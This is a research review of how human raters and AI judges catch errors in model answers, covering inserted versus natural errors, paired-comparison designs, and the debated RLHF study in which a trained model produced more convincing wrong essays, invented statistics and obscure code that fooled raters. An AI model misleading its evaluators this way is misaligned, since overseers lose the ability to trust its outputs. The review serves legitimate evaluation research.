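The figures behind this are indirect. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed the code, taking about 50 minutes per program, and could run it and consult manuals. Other contractors, who had been told about the bug, judged whether each review was comprehensive, meaning it missed no clear and severe problem. More reviews were judged comprehensive when the bug was human-detected. This may partly reflect how severe the bugs were rather than how hard they were to find, since a review that misses a minor bug can still count as comprehensive.

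The human-detected set is also selected, because a person had already caught every bug in it. Suppose half of a model's bugs are obvious and reviewers catch them 80% of the time, while the other half are subtle and reviewers catch them 20% of the time. Reviewers then catch 50% of bugs overall, but four in five of the bugs they catch are obvious, so a second reviewer given only the caught bugs would find 68% of them. Inserted bugs with the same mix as the model's own would therefore look 18 points harder than the human-detected ones. The inserted set, by contrast, was selected for harder bugs, because contractors discarded those that a critic found easily. We can't tell from this comparison how either set relates to all the bugs in ChatGPT's code.

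A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that natural errors can also be very hard to spot. The researchers sampled ChatGPT many times on difficult competition problems, until they had both programs that passed the tests and programs that failed. Contractors saw one of each, with a model's critique of both, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Their accuracy dropped sharply as the problems got harder, and with enough sampling the researchers could find pairs that contractors struggled to tell apart. These errors, which no one had inserted, were hard to spot because a model had made them while trying to solve a hard problem and because the researchers had searched for difficult cases.

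Automated reviewers show a gap in the opposite direction from OpenAI's. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tests language models as reviewers of code that describes computer hardware. Twelve models reviewed the same designs with real bugs from code written by language models and with "mutants", which change a single operator in correct code. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 mutants (1.8%). Ten of the twelve missed more real bugs than mutants. The suggested explanation is that a mutant changes one visible symbol, while a real bug is in code that a model generated to look right.

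The two results don't conflict, because the errors were inserted in different ways. OpenAI's contractors were experienced programmers trying to fool a critic, while the hardware mutants came from a fixed recipe. Inserted errors aren't inherently harder or easier to catch than natural ones, so a researcher who uses them has to measure their difficulty, preferably against a sample of the model's wrong answers that no rater has already screened. Collecting such a sample isn't always possible. *Tricky²* (2026) uses programs with inserted bugs but accepts that natural faults would be more realistic.

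### Plausible errors and representative errors

Inserted errors can look natural and still misrepresent the errors they replace. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people read faulty Java programs written by students or by a language model imitating them. They judged 164 of the model's 196 programs (84%) to be student work, and on average rated its errors as more plausible than the real ones (4.27 against 3.78). But more than two-thirds of the model's errors were faulty conditions or boundary mistakes, such as stopping a loop one step early. The students' errors were more varied, and 28% fitted none of the main categories.

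The model wrote these programs from scratch rather than editing correct ones, but the lesson applies to editors too. A person asked for a believable mistake tends to think of a textbook one. Each error passes inspection on its own, but the set omits the odd and muddled mistakes that real writers make. To detect this, researchers need to compare the proportion of each error type with its proportion in a sample of real wrong answers.

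Matching the proportions may not be enough either. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach small language models to notice their own mistakes in four-digit multiplication and 4×4 sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the worked solutions used for training, they replaced between one and four correct steps with wrong ones, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the right step. They based the errors on mistakes that models made on these tasks.

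The artificial errors imitated real ones well on multiplication. The researchers collected 100 incorrect solutions from each model and drew 10,000 artificial errors for the step where the model went wrong. These included exact matches for 95% to 99% of the real errors, depending on the model. But the training brought gains of less than five points on multiplication, and about ten points on sudoku for two of the three models.

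The trained models had learned to spot artificial errors but often missed natural ones. The researchers tested them on solutions that stopped right after a mistake. The natural errors came from a copy of the same model trained only on correct solutions. In multiplication, Google's Gemma recognised 83% of the artificial errors and 20% of the natural ones. In sudoku, Alibaba's Qwen recognised 94% of the artificial errors and 8% of the natural ones. Qwen did better in multiplication, recognising 100% and 78%, but it corrected 99% of the artificial errors and only 40% of the natural ones. In a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it repeated the original mistake.

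Wu and colleagues conclude that the artificial errors covered the natural ones without matching the contexts in which models make them. The details of the coverage test support this. An error counted as covered if it appeared once in 10,000 draws, a loose standard that an error with a 1 in 3,000 chance would meet 96% of the time. The test also included only steps where a model had actually gone wrong, whereas the training errors fell on steps chosen at random. Models make mistakes at particular steps because something there misleads them, and it may mislead them again when they check. Detectors trained on deliberately deceptive models can similarly fail on other models.

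The experiment used tiny models and no people, so it provides little evidence about how well raters find errors, but people may have a similar weakness. A natural error often comes from a misconception, and raters who share the misconception will miss it. An error of the same type inserted at an arbitrary place doesn't come from a misconception, and a rater who does the sum will notice it. Repair avoids this problem because it leaves the model's mistake where the model made it.

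### Is the inserted error an error?

An inserted error also has to make the answer wrong. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) checked this with people for *FLAWS*, a benchmark that tests whether language models can find mistakes in scientific papers. It uses 713 machine-learning papers with one inserted error each (some papers appear twice, with different errors).

For each paper, a language model listed the main claims and then rewrote one or more passages so that a claim no longer held. The team discarded errors that were obvious, that only repeated a limitation the paper had admitted, or that the same model could find when given the altered paper. This last filter removed many errors. Of the 9,154 errors GPT-5 generated, 468 (about 5%) survived every step, including the conversion to PDF. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,287 of 4,025 (32%) survived.

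Machine-learning researchers then examined one error from each model in each of the same 59 papers. They judged 53 of Gemini's 59 errors (90%) and 57 of GPT-5's (97%) to be valid scientific errors. The rest only restated an assumption, reframed a simplification or drew attention to an existing weakness. The researchers found no edits that clashed with the surrounding text.

When an inserted error is invalid, both answers in the pair are correct, but the gold label for one is "wrong". If 10% of pairs are like this and raters choose at random between the two answers, a true win rate of 69% is measured as 67%. A second expert can prevent this small loss by reading every inserted error without knowing what the editor intended.

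The high validity rates don't show that the errors resemble those in real papers, because nobody compared the two and the filter deliberately kept errors that were hard for a language model to find. The best of the five models tested, GPT-5, located the error in 39% of papers when it could suggest up to ten passages. The benchmark therefore measures how well models find difficult, valid errors that other models wrote. It doesn't measure how often human reviewers would miss them.

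### Which findings bear on repair

Most of the doubts about unnatural errors apply to error insertion alone, while the doubts about editing apply to both methods.

| Study | Source of the edits or errors | Who was tested | Relevance to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues | Translation students and others, correcting a model | People, as editors | Direct: editors change too much and miss errors |
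| Huang and colleagues; Joshi and He | Crowd workers, reversing labels | Models | Partial: editors favour a few kinds of change and leave traces |
| McAleese and colleagues | Contractors, inserting bugs | People and models | Slight: possible traces of editing |
| *RTLReviewBench* | Single-operator changes | Models | Favours keeping real errors, as repair does |
| *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* | A language model, writing whole programs | People | None directly |
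| Wu and colleagues | A program, altering single steps | Models | Favours keeping real errors, as repair does |
| Xi and colleagues | Language models, rewriting passages | People checked validity, models searched | None directly |

Repairing a model's wrong answers is the better method for studying how people judge that model's mistakes, provided the mistakes can be repaired. Researchers who want to use inserted errors instead of natural ones can test the substitution on raters. One group judges the model's real wrong answers one at a time, another judges answers to the same questions with inserted errors, and the researchers compare the two false positive rates. Distinguishing 40% from 50% with 80% power takes about 385 ratings in each group, and distinguishing 30% from 50% takes about 90.

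If the rates differ, sorting the errors by type will show whether the mix of types explains the difference. If it does, the researcher can correct it by inserting the types in their natural proportions. A gap that remains within each type would suggest that raters respond to where and how the model makes its mistakes, in which case the study would need to use only the model's own wrong answers.

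## How raters judge near-identical and freely differing answers

Even a well-made correction may change how raters behave, because comparing two near-identical answers can show them where the error is. When two answers differ freely, raters may choose based on style before looking for an error. Most of the human evidence concerns freely differing answers.

### Length against accuracy

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested length against accuracy on 40 questions that need no specialist knowledge. They had GPT-4 write twelve kinds of answer to each question, six of about 100 words and six with the same features in about 50 words. They paired each kind with every other kind on every question, in both left-right orders, which makes 12 × 11 × 40 = 5,280 comparisons. They hired 377 crowd workers in the United States to judge the pairs, with ties allowed. Twenty experts, each with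 at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 comparisons.

Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Elo uses the same curve as the Bradley–Terry rule, but about 174 Elo points equal one Bradley–Terry point. Ratings start at 1000, and a tie counts as half a win.

| Kind of answer | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
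|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Correct, with bad grammar | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

The crowd rated long answers with several major errors (1025) above short correct ones (970). This 55-point gap gives the long answers an expected score of 58% against the short ones. Experts reversed the order (892 against 1029), which gives the long answers an expected score of 31%.

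The crowd and the experts valued length about equally. Cutting a correct answer to half its length lowered its rating by 121 points with the crowd (0.7 in the choice model) and 133 with the experts (0.8). They differed more on errors. Several major errors lowered a long answer's rating by 66 points (0.4) with the crowd and 270 (1.6) with the experts. The experts' 200 comparisons were spread over twelve kinds of answer, so each kind appeared in only about 33, and an expert rating could easily be off by 50 points. The experts' figures are therefore better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size.

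Wu and Aji point out that their criteria included level of detail, so raters who favoured longer answers were partly following instructions. They then asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy alone, the crowd still rated long answers with several minor errors (1036) above short correct ones (963). Haste may be part of the reason, since workers could submit a choice after 20 seconds and most people need closer to a minute to read two 100-word answers.

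Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write each flawed answer from scratch, with instructions to include errors, so these pairs are not minimal edits. They then corrected by hand any answer that didn't fit the instructions. For a question about dealing with stress, the correct answer recommends exercise, a healthy diet and support from friends. The answer with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. The two have almost no advice in common, and the wrong one is more specific and more entertaining. The 66-point gap therefore combines the effect of the errors with the appeal of everything else GPT-4 wrote. Inserting single errors into the correct answers, as RM-Bench later did for its chat questions, would have separated the two effects.

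### One impression colours the rest

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied what raters reward when they give a text a single overall score. They collected 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides), most of them written by four language models. One group of crowd workers marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. A different group scored the texts from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. Workers saw two texts at a time but judged each one separately.

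The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source material lowered it much less.

People may care more about facts than the low weight suggests. The calculation used factual errors marked by crowd workers, who agreed less about these than about any other kind of error (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement, against 0.94 for refusals). If workers often miss factual errors or mark them wrongly, the calculation will give these errors a low weight even if everyone who notices one minds it a great deal.

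A swapped-input test supports the idea that raters find it hard to judge facts separately. Some pairs included a text that the same model had written for a different request. Workers rightly gave this text the lower score over 97% of the time, because it didn't do what the request asked. But they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though the instructions told them to judge facts in absolute terms and a description of the wrong product can be true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick opinion of the whole text, which then affects their other judgements. If so, asking raters which answer is *correct* instead of which is *better* will remove only part of the effect of style, as the crowd's accuracy ratings in Wu and Aji's study also suggest.

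In another experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either in a cautious, uncertain way or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowd workers marked errors as before, and the researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error. The workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive texts. They marked more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, though this doesn't show which caused which.

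The researchers acknowledge that their checks weren't strictly unbiased. The instructions also changed more than tone. The cautious instructions raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the researchers left refusals out of the comparison. Each text was an independent sample, so no two texts differed only in assertiveness.

### Newer evidence from people

Both studies tested models from 2023, so their figures are out of date, though raters' habits may not have changed. The newer studies of human raters are small or address a related question instead.

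Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, asked 24 undergraduates to compare answers to ten questions about digital circuits. The answers came from versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. For each question, students saw two models' answers side by side and said whether one, the other, both or neither was correct. Every answer to the first seven questions was wrong, but students marked a wrong answer as correct in 68% of their judgements on those questions.

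This is closer to a false positive rate than a win rate, because the pairs contained no correct answer to choose. The marking may have inflated it. An automated judge compared the answers with official solutions and gave no partial credit. On two of the seven questions, the models designed working circuits that ignored wiring the question had fixed, and the judge marked these wrong. A student who accepted one of them was only partly mistaken. Students also knew which model had written each answer and chose which models to compare, so reputation could have influenced them. Even so, the result suggests that seeing a second answer does little to keep students from accepting a wrong one when both are wrong.

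Not every feature of style attracts people on average. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) looked at answers altered in style, for example to make them vaguer, more flattering or fuller of jargon. People chose the flattering version about half the time. They may have ignored the flattery, or those who liked it may have balanced those who didn't. Only the second would lower a win rate, as the even mix of style differences did in the choice model.

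### What a near-identical partner changes

In the train example, the minimal-edit pair has one visible difference, 16:05 in one answer and 16:15 in the other. The psychologists Dedre Gentner and Arthur Markman called this an *alignable* difference, in which two items have different values of a shared feature, such as engine size in two cars. A feature that only one item has, such as "Have a good trip!" in the independent answer, is a nonalignable difference. In experiments in the 1990s, they found that people name differences more easily between similar things than between dissimilar ones, because lining up the matching parts makes the mismatch stand out.

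If raters treat answers the same way, a minimal-edit pair shows them what to check. We can put this in numbers. Suppose a rater checks the deciding step with probability c, gets the check right with probability a, and otherwise picks either answer with equal probability. The win rate is then

P = c·a + (1 − c)/2

If raters get the check right 95% of the time and check 30% of pairs, the correct answer wins 64% of the time. If they check 60% of pairs, it wins 77%. The raters are equally good at adding up the journey in both cases, but b in the choice model would more than double, from 0.55 to 1.2, only because the pair prompted more checking.

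Whether the extra checking that minimal-edit pairs prompt makes the task unrealistically easy depends on the study's purpose. The extra checking helps if a researcher wants to know whether raters can verify an answer when they try. But a researcher who wants to predict the labels that raters produce in RLHF needs them to check as often as they do in ordinary work, and minimal-edit pairs could lead the researcher to overestimate how accurate those labels are.

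The extra attention helps only raters who can check the facts. If two answers give different names for an obscure official, a rater without internet access can only guess (a = 50%), so the win rate stays at 50% however closely the rater looks.

In a 1996 experiment on *joint* and *separate* evaluation, Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a used music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the intact one, while people who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries. A torn cover is obviously a fault, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see another dictionary.

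An arrival time is like the number of entries in a dictionary, which is hard to judge on its own, while a neat layout is like the cover, which is easy to judge. Showing two answers together should therefore make correctness count for more. The comparison is limited, though, because everyone knows that more entries are better, but nobody can tell which of two arrival times is right just by seeing both. Raters can see that the answers disagree, but they still have to calculate the arrival time themselves.

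Raters might also skim two similar answers and treat them as interchangeable. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. More than 1,000 of the prompts were greetings such as "hi there", and the replies often hardly differed. Visitors could vote for a tie, but they chose a winner in 79% of the votes on these greetings, compared with 72.5% of all votes. Jung and colleagues think many of these choices were arbitrary. If raters in a minimal-edit study do the same, their random choices will pull the win rate towards 50%.

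*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports a small check in which eight annotators compared 96 pairs of conversations and the answers they led to, and called 39 pairs (41%) equally good. A minimal-edit study could offer a similar option by asking raters, after they choose, whether the two answers were equally correct. Exactly one answer is correct in such a study, so a rater who says yes either missed the difference or couldn't decide which answer was right.

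### One answer or two on the screen

In single-answer rating, raters have no second answer to compare. In *QED*, Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) gave 354 untrained raters questions, each with a passage of text and a highlighted answer, and asked whether the answer was right. Half of the 100 answers were wrong guesses by a question-answering program, and the researchers told raters that the program was wrong about half the time. Raters still marked about 71% of the answers as correct.

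That figure covers correct and wrong answers together, so it isn't the false positive rate. The accuracy scores imply that raters with no extra help accepted 90% of the correct answers and about 55% of the wrong ones.

Other raters also saw the sentence containing the answer highlighted, and they accepted 53% of the wrong answers. Another group saw that sentence and which phrases in it and the question supposedly referred to the same thing, and accepted 50%. The highlighting helped raters catch only about one more wrong answer in twenty. A rival answer might help more, because the highlighting showed the program's supposed reasoning without suggesting any alternative.

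Acceptance rates from single-answer rating also provide a benchmark for side-by-side rating. Suppose raters who see one answer at a time accept a share A of correct answers and a share F of wrong ones. Now suppose that seeing both answers together adds nothing. A rater who would accept one answer and reject the other chooses the accepted one, and a rater who would accept both or reject both tosses a coin. If the two verdicts are independent, the win rate is

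P = A(1 − F) + ½[AF + (1 − A)(1 − F)] = ½ + (A − F)/2

With the rates from the QED study, this gives 67.5%. This figure is only illustrative, because the right and wrong answers in that study belonged to different questions. In a study that used both answers to each question, a win rate of 80% would suggest that comparison had added about 12 points. Calculating this gain separately for minimal-edit and independent pairs would show whether comparison helps more when the answers are nearly identical. The coin toss is probably too pessimistic, since a rater may accept both answers but trust one more. Confidence ratings would give a better benchmark.

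*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) starts from the long-standing assumption that people judge more reliably when they compare two items than when they rate each alone. It cites studies in which comparison made teachers' assessments of students' writing more consistent and accurate.

Evidence from translators is more mixed. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) asked professionals to judge Japanese translations of English texts by nine systems and one human translator. The professionals saw one to four translations of the same document at once, marked errors and scored each translation from 0 to 100. Some translations appeared twice, to test each rater's consistency. Disagreement in the table is the average gap between two scores for the same translation.

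| Translations on screen | Seconds per passage | Disagreement between people | Disagreement with oneself | Errors marked per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Showing several translations at once saved time, and the team recommends showing three. Showing two, as in a paired rater study, worked less well. Compared with seeing one translation, people agreed with one another only slightly more and with themselves less. They also marked fewer errors and gave higher scores, with the average across the ten sources rising from 73 to 80. If a second text had helped them find mistakes, they should have marked more. They may have overlooked errors or stopped marking doubtful ones, but these explanations can't be distinguished without a gold label for each error.

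Zouhar and colleagues also tested whether similarity lowers scores, because they worried that someone who had found an error in one translation would look for it in similar ones. They compared scores for a system's translations on screens with more similar and less similar neighbours. The difference averaged 0.2 points out of 100. This is the closest human test of whether similar texts change raters' judgements, but it doesn't settle the question for minimal-edit pairs. Two ordinary translations of a paragraph usually differ in many places, so no single difference stands out the way the difference between 16:05 and 16:15 does.

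Nobody appears to have shown people the same wrong answers in both minimal-edit and independent pairs. The four-answer design would do this for its interaction test.

### Automated judges

Researchers have compared the two formats more directly with automated judges, but people may behave differently. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) gave language models two sets of answer pairs. One contained 319 misleading pairs, in which the worse answer looked polished but didn't follow the instruction. The other contained 1,131 judgements of ordinary pairs. The models either saw both answers together and chose one, or scored each answer alone, with the higher score winning. The table shows how often the result matched the human label.

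| Judge | Misleading pairs, one at a time | Misleading pairs, side by side | Ordinary pairs, one at a time | Ordinary pairs, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

Side-by-side judging did worse on misleading pairs and better on ordinary ones. The loss on misleading pairs was 16 points for the weakest judge and 2 for the strongest, so it may be even smaller for newer models.

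Jeong and colleagues read the explanations behind 100 wrong choices and found that 64 accurately described what was wrong with the chosen answer, so the judge had often identified the fault and picked the answer anyway. Wu and Aji had found that GPT-4 sometimes preferred a long answer with major errors to a short correct one, even after detecting the errors. Automated judges also favor flattery more than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, they chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time.

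Having the judge assess each answer separately before comparing them recovered much of the loss. GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 36.1% to 54.2% on misleading pairs, while GPT-4o barely changed. Human raters could similarly write a short note on each answer before choosing. They may not need this step for the same reason the judge did, but it would be cheap to test on half the raters.

*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) gives a more favourable account of side-by-side judging. A fairly small model, gpt-oss-20b, compared answers on five tests with known solutions, and its choices were used to rank between 10 and 27 models per test. On four tests, only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order compared with a ranking by accuracy. On the fifth, a test of factual knowledge, 20% were in the wrong order, compared with 38% when the same judge marked each answer right or wrong on its own.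 Adjusting for length and formatting made little difference to the rankings, even though almost 60% of the comparisons were between two right answers or two wrong ones.

A judge can rank models almost perfectly and still pick the wrong answer in many misleading pairs, because a ranking averages over thousands of comparisons. A longer answer may win unfairly on one question and lose unfairly on the next, and these effects largely cancel unless one model's answers are consistently longer. They don't fully cancel in a win rate, as the even mix in the choice model showed.

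## Is a persuasive style a confound or the thing being studied?

In most paired rater studies, style is a *confound*, a second cause that could produce the same result as the one under study. The researcher wants to know whether raters notice errors, but an attractive layout can also affect their ratings. When the researcher instead wants to know whether a model has learned to make its wrong answers convincing, style is part of what the study measures.

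A minimal-edit pair holds persuasive style fixed. A pair of independent samples lets style affect the ratings, but can't show whether it persuaded raters or they simply missed the error. The best-known study of a model that fools its raters used neither kind of pair.

### Raters before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues tested the same model before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the reading task, the model received a question about a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens, along with the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. It had to choose one and argue for it. In the programming task, it wrote Python programs to solve algorithm problems.

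The team trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's judgements of arguments on the same task, and the other, more general one learned from votes on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena). In programming, the team rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule after a pilot in which people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between two raters (0.63).

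Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, rated the reading task, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering rated the programs. The team had hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programs, then dropped those who did badly in a training round, including readers who agreed with whatever the model argued. The remaining raters were probably harder to fool than average.

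Raters judged answers to 250 questions from each dataset. Each rater saw one answer at a time, didn't know which version of the model had written it, and never saw a question twice. Within the short time limits, readers had the passage on screen and programmers could run the code on their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct judgements.

| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
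|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers were barely more accurate after training, and carelessness doesn't explain why raters approved more of them. Raters used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The error rate rose for 71% or 76% of the readers, depending on the reward model, and for 90% of the programmers. With only ten programmers, the last result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

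### Two wrong answers and no correct partner

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so that question difficulty couldn't cause the difference in rates. Each comparison is therefore between two wrong answers to the same question, and neither is paired with a correct answer.

The reading task had only two options, so two wrong answers to a question must support the same option and can differ only in how they argue for it. The rise from 41.0% to 65.1% means the trained model's arguments for the same false conclusions were more convincing. Two wrong programs, however, can contain different bugs. In one example, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and the rater quickly found its fault. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% but passed every test the rater wrote. The trained model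 may have written code that was harder to read, made errors that were harder to trigger, or both.

The sample is modest, with about 100 pairs of wrong answers per comparison. The team drew 200 of the 250 questions in equal numbers from those both versions got right and those both got wrong. With one judgement per answer, each rise in the false positive rate has a margin of error of about 13 points. All three rises are larger than that, but their exact sizes are uncertain.

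A higher false positive rate could also mean that raters had become more willing to accept everything, right or wrong. The other figures make it possible to check. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that raters accept, and f the share of wrong answers they accept. Then

approval = p·a + (1 − p)·f

error rate = p·(1 − a) + (1 − p)·f

Subtracting the second line from the first gives p·(2a − 1), so if p stays the same,

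change in a = (change in approval − change in error rate) / 2p

About half the reading answers were correct. Acceptance of correct answers therefore fell by about 10 points with the task's own reward model and rose by about 2 with the general one. In programming it hardly changed, whatever the value of p. So raters accepted many more wrong answers but not many more right ones, which means they had become worse at telling the two apart.

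This calculation requires the study to include correct answers, which matter just as much in a newer experiment. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems they probably could not solve themselves. Each person saw four correct and four wrong answers, and each group of 25 people saw one kind of explanation. The acceptance rates for wrong answers below are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

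| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| The model's full working | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the working | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The one-sided argument did harm if judged only by the false positive rate, which rose from 53% to 58%. But people who saw it also accepted more of the correct answers, by 14 points, and their judgements were slightly more accurate overall. Palod and colleagues conclude that only seeing arguments both for and against an answer helped people tell right from wrong. People who saw both accepted the fewest wrong answers, but they were no more accurate than people who saw the model's full working. Each row covers only about 200 judgements,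 so differences in accuracy of less than about ten points could be due to chance.

### The dispute over the training

Wen and colleagues describe their training as standard RLHF, which would make the result a warning about ordinary practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 post on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR. They had planned to build on the study and found two problems in its code for the reading task.

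First, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough to answer the questions, and 88.6% of the training set and 86.4% of the validation set failed. Second, the reward models were not given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

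The first problem alone nearly guaranteed that accuracy wouldn't improve. If 13.6% of questions are answerable and the model gets all of those right and guesses the rest, it scores 13.6 + 86.4/2, or about 57%, and it started at about 52%. GPT-4o counted a question as answerable only if the text settled it beyond doubt, so partial clues could raise this ceiling a little. Because the model had almost nothing to gain from being right, it could improve its reward mainly by being more convincing.

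Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%. To isolate the effect of the missing text, they went back to the shortened passages and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell while the reward rose, as it had in the original setup. In their summary, they attribute that pattern entirely to the missing text, but this last run suggests that the older model or the prompts also contributed.

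Wen and colleagues reply in the version of the critique posted on the LessWrong forum in December 2025 that they intended the reward models to be flawed, because people with little time can't check long passages either. They add that common training software also shortens texts, that they never instructed or directly rewarded the model to deceive, and that intention is a matter of degree. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper doesn't mention these choices, and that judges in the earlier work it followed had help that this reward model lacked, such as a tool that verified quotations.

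The critics are right that the paper can't show how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model, because a developer who wants correct answers would normally let the model read the text it is asked about. But the critique concerns how the model came to write persuasive wrong answers, and the raters did accept those answers more often. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the human study, so we don't know whether the wrong answers of their improved model, which still gets 28% of questions wrong, would fool people more or less often than before.

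The critics also didn't retrain the programming model. For that model, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. The critics say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The critique therefore affects the programming result less, although that result depends on only ten raters.

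### A correct partner for a persuasive essay

Suppose a researcher wanted to pair wrong answers in the reading task with correct ones. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the question is what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals, which are free to read. Both versions of the model chose the wrong option, that publishers would have more money. The trained model supported this answer with made-up statistics about economic gains in Britain and Australia, and the rater wrote that the figures showed it was correct.

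A minimal edit can't repair this essay. Changing only the chosen option leaves figures that don't support the new conclusion, the same problem as in the answer about whether 91 is prime. Replacing the figures as well removes what made the essay persuasive. The more convincing a wrong essay is, the more of its text supports the wrong conclusion, so requiring a minimal edit would tend to exclude the answers the study is about.

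The figures also make it hard to separate style from error. The gold label in the reading task covers only the chosen option, so evidence counts as style. But a rater who believes an invented statistic has missed a falsehood, which is a different failure from liking a confident tone. If each quotation and figure had its own gold label, the researcher could count how often raters accepted wrong answers with invented evidence and how often they accepted wrong answers without it.

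Sampling a separate correct essay avoids rewriting, but the trained model would rarely produce both a correct and a wrong essay for the same question. When Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original training, their models chose a single option letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. Even if the exceptions were spread evenly over the questions, eight attempts would yield both for at most about 15% of questions. The researcher would instead have to instruct the trained model to argue for the correct option.

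Raters already see both options, so the extra essay adds the missing argument for the right one. If raters prefer the correct essay most of the time, they can tell a true argument from a false one by the same writer. If they prefer it half the time, the model can write equally persuasive essays for either side and raters have no way to check it. A rate well below half would be the most worrying result, because it would mean the model writes more persuasive essays for the wrong option. In all three cases, the researcher still wouldn't know which feature of the essays raters responded to.

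### A correct partner for an obscure program

Programs are easier to repair, unless they fail so many tests that they need a new method. If a program mishandles one unusual input, a programmer may be able to fix it in a line or two, and running the full set of tests then gives it a new gold label. The repaired program keeps the structure of the original, which matters because Wen and colleagues found that the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so raters gave up following the logic and relied on their own tests.

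In a repaired pair, the rater's usual method of writing tests may not help. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote. If the repaired program passes them too, the rater has to work out which version of the changed line is right. Side-by-side rating does give the rater a new method, running both programs on the same unusual input. If the outputs differ, the rater knows that at least one program is wrong, even without knowing the right output.

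An independently sampled correct program would probably look quite different from the wrong one. If it is clearly organised, raters can read it, confirm that it works and choose it without finding the bug in the other. If it is as tangled as the wrong one, they again have to test the programs.

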